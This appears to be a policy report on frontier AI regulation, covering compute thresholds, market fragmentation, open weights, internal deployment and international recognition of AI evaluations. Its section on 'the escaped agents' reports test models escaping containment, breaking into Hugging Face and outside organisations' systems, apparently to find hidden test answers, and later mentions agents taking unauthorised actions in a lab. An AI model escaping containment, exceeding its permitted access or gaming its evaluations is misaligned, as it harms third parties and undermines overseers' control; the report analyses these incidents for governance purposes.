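SB 53 therefore requires no model report for most of the year's Claude models, although the law was written for frontier models. Anthropic must still publish a framework if it has trained any model above the law's compute threshold, which one commenter on the post considers likely for its Mythos and Fable models. The EU's lower threshold would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations but not one trained with 9 × 10²⁴.

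Better methods lower the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Lawmakers expected some change, so the Commission can change the EU threshold or designate a model below it, and a California agency must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027.

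Developers have begun to discuss a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is often expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what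 they can do.

### Why no regime issues a safety certificate

China comes closest in form, because a company can't open its chatbot to the public until officials have registered it. But Carvao describes the system as closely tied to information control, and passing a test for acceptable answers is little evidence of whether a model can break into a network. In the EU, the Commission's powers cover more of the dangers that frontier models pose. It can take a model off the market, but a developer doesn't need its approval to release one.

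European regulators have stated how much risk they would accept from drones, but no government has done so for AI models. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no yearly probability above which a developer must withhold a model. A developer that accepts a chance of one in 1,000 and another that accepts one in a million could both publish a framework and comply.

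Models also change too fast for the kind of review cars get. If a developer releases a new version every three months, an assessment as long as the one Tesla's system went through would end six versions later. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that under advance review innovation would "move at the speed of Washington". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, accepts reviews that take a few days or weeks. A short review is possible if it covers only a few dangers. Carvao wants Congress to define those dangers, the models subject to review and the deadlines. Such a review would support a narrow finding, for example that testers could not get the model to carry out a certain kind of attack.

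A broader certificate would need a defined use. The FDA judged IDx-DR on one task, detecting diabetic eye disease. A general-purpose model isn't limited to one task, and the companies that build on it change what it can do. The same model may be harmless in a homework tutor and dangerous in an agent that has access to a company's servers.

AI developers run most of the tests, as makers of cars and medical devices often do. NHTSA can buy a helmet and repeat a published test, but an AI regulator has no settled test to repeat and usually needs the developer's help to access an unreleased model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that measurement is also becoming harder.

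Outside evaluators depend on the developer for both access to evidence and permission to publish it. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for the October assessment, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose that material was redacted and which findings relied on it, but readers cannot check those findings. Government testers face a different kind of pressure. Mills cites an Associated Press report that staff at the American testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

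California is trying to build up a supply of independent AI auditors. Under laws passed in 2026, the state will certify them, and their registry must be fully running by January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. The laws do not yet require an audit of any model.

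## Whether differing AI rules split the market or invite arbitrage

Critics of diverging AI rules fear that developers will keep their best models out of strict markets (fragmentation) and do regulated work where the rules are easiest (arbitrage).

### What fragmentation requires

Even where complying with the rules costs a developer more than a market is worth, markets stay split only if the developer can keep its versions separate by border and users can't get around that separation.

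Cost alone should rarely keep a large developer out of the EU. Suppose a company makes €300 million a year in profit there, and the tests and reports that only the EU requires cost €5 million for a new model. Releasing the model there three months late could cost the company up to €75 million in profit, so complying at launch makes financial sense. The additional work may also be modest. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found precedents for most of the Code's safety measures in the documents of at least five companies.

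Fines matter more than paperwork for companies that sell little in Europe, because the maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover. A company that earns a tenth of its revenue in the EU risks at most 30 per cent of a year's EU revenue. A company that earns 2 per cent there risks up to one and a half times its annual EU revenue, and might sensibly stay out of the EU market.

EU and British start-ups also report losing an average of €94,000 to €322,000 a year each to delayed AI launches, according to a survey for ACT, a trade association of app makers, cited by Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. ACT campaigns against such rules, so the figures are probably too high.

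A developer gains less from releasing different versions of a model by region than from switching off a feature in one region, because a dangerous-capability test gives the same result for every market. Once the company has run the test for Europe, it saves nothing by keeping an untested version for everyone else. Companies can more easily vary products by region to meet privacy and competition rules, because those rules concern particular users' data or particular rivals' access to a device.

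Individuals can often get round a regional restriction with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. Businesses are less likely to do this, because they need a valid contract and licence.

### What companies have withheld

The early cases concerned personal data. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline for four weeks in 2023, and Meta held its assistant back from the EU from June 2024 to March 2025 after the Irish regulator objected to its plans to train on users' posts. Apple released its Apple Intelligence tools in the EU about five months later than in the United States, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, for the delay.

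| Product | Where people could not get it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot, early 2025 | Italy; new downloads in South Korea for about two months | Told Italy that EU law did not apply to it; admitted shortcomings under Korean privacy law |
| Meta's Llama 4 image-and-text models, April 2025 | Licence excludes EU companies and residents, but not users of products built on the models | None in the licence; Meta had earlier called Europe's regulatory environment unpredictable |
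| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | European Economic Area and Switzerland, at launch | Still working on access |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods, September 2025 | EU, until December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Anthropic's models, September 2025 | Companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are | Legal and security risks |

No company in the European cases named the AI Act's safety duties as its reason, although Meta's complaint was vague enough to include them. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports a study that also points to privacy law. This evidence is limited because the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. Before then, a developer risked little by releasing a model in Europe and finishing the paperwork later.

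The sharpest restrictions of 2026 originated in the United States. In June, OpenAI confined the limited release of a new model to the country, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). Anthropic faced a restriction on access by foreign nationals and shut off the affected models for everyone, including Americans, because it could not reliably comply. A company can estimate a user's location from a network address, but not their citizenship.

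### What could move, and what the law follows

Arbitrage works if the regulated activity can move and the law does not follow it. EU rules on general-purpose models mostly apply according to where a model is offered. Stan quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who says an American address does not put a laboratory beyond the regulator's reach. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. China's registration rules and South Korea's AI law also cover foreign companies that serve users in those countries.

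| What a developer could move | What the EU's rules follow | Gain from moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Where the model is on offer | Little |
| Training | Where the model is on offer | Little, if the model is for sale in the EU |
| Testing before release | Disputed: exempt, or covered if the effects reach the EU | Little, since the exemption applies anywhere |
| Use inside the company | Disputed: perhaps where staff work or use the results | Possibly some |
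| Publication of weights | Where people can obtain the model, in effect everywhere | Little in law, more in practice |

No frontier developer is known to have moved its headquarters or training to escape an AI safety law. Electricity, chips and staff matter far more to the choice of site. Customers can also impose the rules on firms abroad. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, describes firms that face the Act's requirements through contracts, or as a condition of winning EU business, even where the law may not apply to them directly.

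### Open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Once the weights are published, borders do little to restrict access to them. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, denies European companies the right to use the models, which deters a bank or carmaker but does not stop a hobbyist or someone with worse intentions from copying the files.

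The regulator's usual remedies also stop working once a developer publishes a model for download. The developer of a hosted model, which users reach over the internet, can repair its safeguards for every user overnight. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw an open model, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Under Commission guidance, a company that modifies another's model counts as the provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation, and removing safeguards takes far less.

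A strict country gains little protection by restraining only its own developers, even if none of them relocates. Suppose six developers in different countries could each publish the weights of an equally dangerous model, and each independently has a 25 per cent chance of doing so within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is 82 per cent. If one country forbids its developer to publish, the chance falls only to 76 per cent.

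Mills describes an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, argued that limiting open weights would concentrate AI in a few closed firms. They also presented openness as a safeguard, because users can inspect a model instead of trusting its developer. That access helps people find a model's faults, including people who want to exploit them.

The law can also burden the wrong publishers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who post models alongside their papers on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may become liable under the Act without having the money or staff to comply. The Commission can easily find a university in Paris, whereas a developer with no European assets can ignore a fine.

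### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. Companies can use such models to write code and help build successor models.

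Whether the AI Act covers this use is unsettled. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Pistillo's main counter-argument is that a model normally has to be part of a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to files and computers, to be useful inside a company. Under the Act's preamble, Pistillo argues, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. On this reading, a developer could have legal duties for a model months before releasing it to the public.

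The preamble also contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could invoke it for a tool that sorts staff expenses, but would have more trouble invoking it for an agent that builds the next commercial model.

Geography may still matter. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and shares the results with EU staff for use in their work. The Act might then apply, because it covers systems whose output is used in the Union. A company could try to avoid this by keeping the results from its EU staff. California's SB 53 would be harder to avoid this way, because it also requires large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

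### The EU and the escaped agents

In summer 2026, this legal puzzle became an enforcement question. During a hacking test in July, OpenAI models, including its flagship Sol, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, they were looking for the hidden answers to their own test. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

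Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three escapes, in which Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model entered the systems of three outside organisations. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models connected to the internet.

The AI Office judged the documents that both companies had volunteered to be insufficient and asked for more in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that its questions cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, including whether the test environments can contain the models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission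 had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

The companies' best legal defence is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports the view of Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as having been put into service. A Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the law during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

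Scannell's argument is strongest for the unreleased Anthropic model, because the exemption covers testing before a model goes on the market. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which Pistillo lists among the models Anthropic had already released. The OpenAI incident affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, whereas the Commission was still asking whether any of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered were based in the EU.

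Reporting duties may be easier to enforce. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Commission evidently thinks the Act already applied to a test that went wrong. It also told Soares that developers' risk duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

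Under either reading of the exemption, developers have little reason to move their tests abroad. If Scannell is right, pre-release testing is exempt wherever it happens, and if the Commission is right, the deciding factor is where the damage occurs. Developers still have an incentive to keep describing a model as under test. A court could limit this by asking what the model was doing, since it is hard to call an agent an experiment when it writes a company's production code.

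A formal investigation would not lead immediately to a fine, because companies can see the case file and answer preliminary findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces these procedural rules. Ordering a model off the market would also do little if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggests that regulators might instead restrict models' internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

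### Evidence for one global version

Differing rules could also lead companies to build to the strictest standard for all customers, which is known as the Brussels effect. The most visible sign of this in AI is the EU's Code of Practice. Most leading Western developers have signed it, with Meta the notable exception, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Signing does not prove that the EU changed developers' behaviour, because the Code's measures largely overlap with what they were already doing.

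The largest published count comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which collected data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Only 13 per cent had any AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those, or about 205 companies, cited the EU AI Act in their disclosures. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample.

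A company can also cite a law without building one product that satisfies it in every market. Hajdari describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation, but notes in the same article that the Act binds foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU. Some of the 96 may therefore simply be complying with the law in Europe. To show a Brussels effect, researchers would have to find companies giving customers outside the EU, for example in Brazil, a protection that only European law requires.

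There is also evidence in the other direction. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* notes that some American technology firms redesigned only their European services instead of applying EU rules elsewhere. According to AI World, the Brookings Institution predicted in 2023 that the EU's AI rules would have a real but uneven effect abroad, with most of the outright bans confined to the EU market. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, expects countries that import AI to follow the EU's approach more readily than countries that want their own AI industry, which may prefer domestic rules even at a higher cost.

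### Which prediction fits which models

So far, developers of hosted frontier models seem to offer the same underlying model across regions, with differences in features and timing. Safety testing costs little compared with European sales, and developers can use the results everywhere. A large fine over the summer's escapes could change that, mainly for developers with few European customers.

The availability of consumer AI features does differ between markets, usually for months rather than years, and mostly because of privacy and competition law. Repealing the AI Act's safety duties would not have brought Apple Intelligence or Meta's assistant to Europe sooner. The most lasting split is between China and the West. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, and the US and Chinese governments now influence who may use the strongest models.

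Arbitrage is a more serious concern for open-weight models, because a model released in one permissive country reaches users in every strict one. For internal models, the cheapest way to avoid European obligations may be to postpone release, since the developer can leave the model, staff and computers where they are and gives up only the revenue from selling the model.

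## Whether one country's AI evaluation can count in another

Mutual recognition would save developers little because they can already reuse their safety tests in every market. Governments would gain more, because checking a frontier model takes specialist staff, secure computers and the developer's cooperation, and few governments have all three. If Kenya could rely on a British evaluation, for example, it would learn about a model it may be unable to test itself.

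Whether Kenya could safely accept another country's AI evaluation depends on whether the assumptions behind mutual recognition of aircraft also hold for AI: similar levels of safety, competent and independent assessors, the same product and conditions of use, shared findings, and a right to withdraw.

### The network of AI institutes

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China does not belong to it. The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES. It has no power over developers, but its members develop testing methods together and compare results.

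Just before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same tests to the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage of text. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions cannot be answered from the passage, which tests whether the model makes up an answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores.

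| Test (score out of 100) | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the institutes set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software read those answers differently. On SQuAD 2.0, the American team had the model reason step by step and refined its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. The American SQuAD score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, and with a pass mark of 80 the model would have passed only the American test. Yet each institute reported an uncertainty of less than half a point, so their error margins evidently left out the choice of set-up.

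A later exercise tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States. In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks, ten times each, and then changed one setting at a time. Removing a tool, rewording the instructions or doubling the text limit made little difference. More randomness in the answers worsened one model's results but not the other's. These findings are encouraging for recognition, but the models solved so few of the harder tasks that changing the settings could have made little difference there.

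How institutes count repeated attempts can matter more. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks on some attempts but not on others. An institute that requires only one success in ten attempts would credit the model with all 45, while an institute that requires ten successes would credit it with none and score it 57 percentage points lower.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight points that members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, members agreed that evaluators should set their objectives before testing, report enough for others to repeat the work, and consider other languages and cultures. They left five questions open, including what information to share and how to test a whole system rather than a model alone.

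In July the network issued its first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should score every model's answers in the same way, but they may adapt the instructions to each model to find out what it can do at its best. They should tune those instructions on one set of questions and report results from another. The guidance leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards, studies of whether a model helps novices do harm, and the interpretation of results, all subjects on which decisions about dangerous models depend heavily. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

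### Similar levels of safety

A government can accept another's judgment that a model is safe enough only if the two tolerate similar levels of risk, and nobody can compare those levels until governments state them. The computation thresholds in EU and Californian law only determine which models the rules cover, not how much risk is acceptable. Reviews also differ in scope. The American pre-release review was to cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so other countries could not rely on it for open-weight models.

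A government can still accept another country's test results without accepting its decision, as OECD members do with chemical tests. In April 2026 the British institute reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Another government could accept that finding and make its own decision about release. It should also recognise that ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

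### Competent and independent testers

The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on qualifications and independence. It put a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and reported on the discussion that October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. According to the report, evaluators should know the relevant field, such as biology, have the skills to test models, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office describes these views as open to change.

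Existing accreditation standards would cover part of the work. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires competence, impartiality and valid methods, and accreditation bodies in many countries already accept each other's decisions under it. It suits an automated test with a fixed scoring rule, but it is harder to apply to a team that spends weeks inventing new ways around a model's safeguards, because that work has no settled method to validate. ISO/IEC 42006 covers auditors of a company's AI management system, but meeting it does not show that an auditor can measure a model's hacking ability.

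Governments could jointly assess AI evaluators, as regulators do with auditors in the single audit programme for medical devices. Governments would also need to know which results came from the developer's own staff, as foreign regulators needed to with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The same model, in English and in Swahili

An evaluation applies to a particular version of a model, with particular safeguards and tools. NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record which company hosted the model, because the same model can have materially different abilities on different hosts. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners in September 2026, has relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A test of how often it refuses dangerous requests would therefore be a poor guide to how often a model for the public refuses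 them.

Language is a harder problem. Suppose Britain tests a model only in English, and Kenya, where many people write in Swahili, recognises the result. The finding about what the model can do still applies fairly well in Kenya. In the network's first joint test, Llama did much better on exam questions in English than in Swahili. If other models follow the same pattern, an English test shows close to the most a model can do, and a Kenyan attacker who knows English can get the same performance from it.

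Findings about safeguards may not hold in another country. Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in English and 80 per cent in Swahili, and that its answers to the rest are useful 80 per cent of the time in English and half the time in Swahili. Out of 1,000 harmful requests in each language, 40 succeed in English (50 × 0.8) and 100 in Swahili (200 × 0.5), so the model is more dangerous in Swahili even though it is less capable in it. An attacker in Britain could use a translation program to exploit this gap, so the English test understates the risk there too.

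The measured differences between languages are less regular than in this example. Seah and colleagues tested two agents on 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, in each of nine languages. The larger model behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14 to 35 per cent. Results were slightly safer in English overall, but no language was consistently safer across models and types of task. Each combination ran only once, and translation errors broke some of the tools, so part of the variation is noise.

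Translating the test and having another AI model mark the answers would not be enough to fill the gap for Kenya. The AI judges disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, generally most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and were usually more lenient. An earlier exercise in ten languages had similar problems with subjective marking and imperfect translation, according to South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

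Kenya could instead accept the British findings on capability and test the safeguards itself, with Swahili speakers marking the responses. Testing about 75 harmful requests in each language would give it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in the example. Kenya's institute has already written ten of the fraud tasks for the joint exercise.

### Shared findings and secret tests

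Evaluators keep some test questions private, because a model that has seen them in training will score higher than it should. They also have reason to hide methods that would help an attacker. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. UK AISI describes the Canadian position as maximum transparency with exceptions for sensitive material, such as biological data and ways of defeating safeguards.

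If a government cannot see the questions in another country's AI evaluation, it cannot tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was easy. Two institutes could partly solve this problem by running their secret tests on the same open model and comparing the scores. If the scores agree, each has some reason to trust the other's results on a closed model.

Commercial secrets are harder to work around. A foreign government that relied on METR's October assessment of Anthropic would see only the redacted version available to the public.

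### Who can act after release

Aviation agreements let a country stop relying on its partner's approvals. With AI models, withdrawals have so far come from the country of origin. On 12 June 2026, American officials reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull its new Mythos and Fable models, citing a national security threat without giving details. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) cites a source saying that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before release. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) explains that the administration used export controls because that month's executive order gave it no power to stop a release.

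The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". A government that had relied on the American tests would have lost access to the model without learning whether those tests had missed something.

If the relying country finds the danger instead, its powers to respond vary. The European Commission could use its enforcement powers, but Britain's institute can only publish its findings or ask the developer to act.

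### Washington, London and access to models

Britain's institute, unlike an aviation regulator, relies on developers to voluntarily share the models it is meant to examine. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, which ITPro reports had never happened with an Anthropic model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports an official as saying that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and made the request "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The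 White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times.

The American reasoning has some force, since a model that finds software flaws could be turned against American networks. But testing in sequence takes longer. If the American review takes the full 30 days before release and Britain needs another two weeks, either the release is delayed or the British tests come too late to influence it. Testing in parallel avoids both problems, and a second tester can find what the first misses. In August the British institute's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory.

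The reversal restored permission, but Washington could make the same request about the next model, so any country that relies on British evaluations also depends on American policy.

### Openings in existing law

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a foreign body do the work of a European notified body if its country has a mutual recognition agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. Under the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 127*, the Commission should pursue such agreements. These provisions concern high-risk systems such as medical software. General-purpose models do not go through notified bodies, so an agreement under Article 39 would not cover a test of Claude or ChatGPT.

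In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes, but it does not commit either government to accept the other's evaluation results. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries promise to work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. They will also share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Kenya, Japan and France belong to the network of institutes but not to Five Eyes.

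Some American states take into account whether companies follow rules or frameworks other than the state's own. California's SB 53 lets a state office designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's rule or stricter, and developers that follow the federal rule then satisfy the state's. Texas gives some protection in court to companies that follow a risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, or another recognised framework. Neither law accepts a foreign government's evaluation as a substitute for the state's requirements.

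### Proposals for an international body

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country enforces minimum standards on its own developers, much as the UN's aviation agency audits governments' supervision of airlines. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries. The import ban would give governments a reason to supervise developers properly, and certification would spare each country from judging every foreign tester. But members would first have to agree on minimum standards, and they have no common level of acceptable risk on which to base them.

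Political interest in international oversight of AI has grown. Canada's prime minister signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which was launched at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. Britain has promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, and *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government is preparing to call for international regulation. President Trump has repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements, though The Straits Times reports signs of a shift. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so an international body without either country would have much less to supervise.

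### Which forms of recognition could come first

The table ranks forms of recognition from the most feasible to the least.

| Form of recognition | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Network guidance on automated tests | Guidance on agents and safeguards |
| Shared results on released models | Joint tests in several languages | A common report format, more human markers |
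| Accepted evaluators | The AI Office's provisional criteria | Final criteria that other governments also use |
| Accepted tests of unreleased models | Voluntary access in Britain and the United States | Assured access, a safe way to share secret findings |
| Accepted certificates | Provisions for high-risk systems in the AI Act | Certificates for general-purpose models, a common level of risk |

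Countries can share results on released models without a new law. South Korea and Singapore have already tested AI agents together for data leaks, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*. Accepting each other's evaluators should be easier than accepting each other's tests of unreleased models, because governments can agree on evaluators' qualifications without U.S. permission to see a model.

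Medical software may get a recognised certificate long before any chatbot does, because the EU already has a certificate for medical software and a legal route for accepting foreign assessors.
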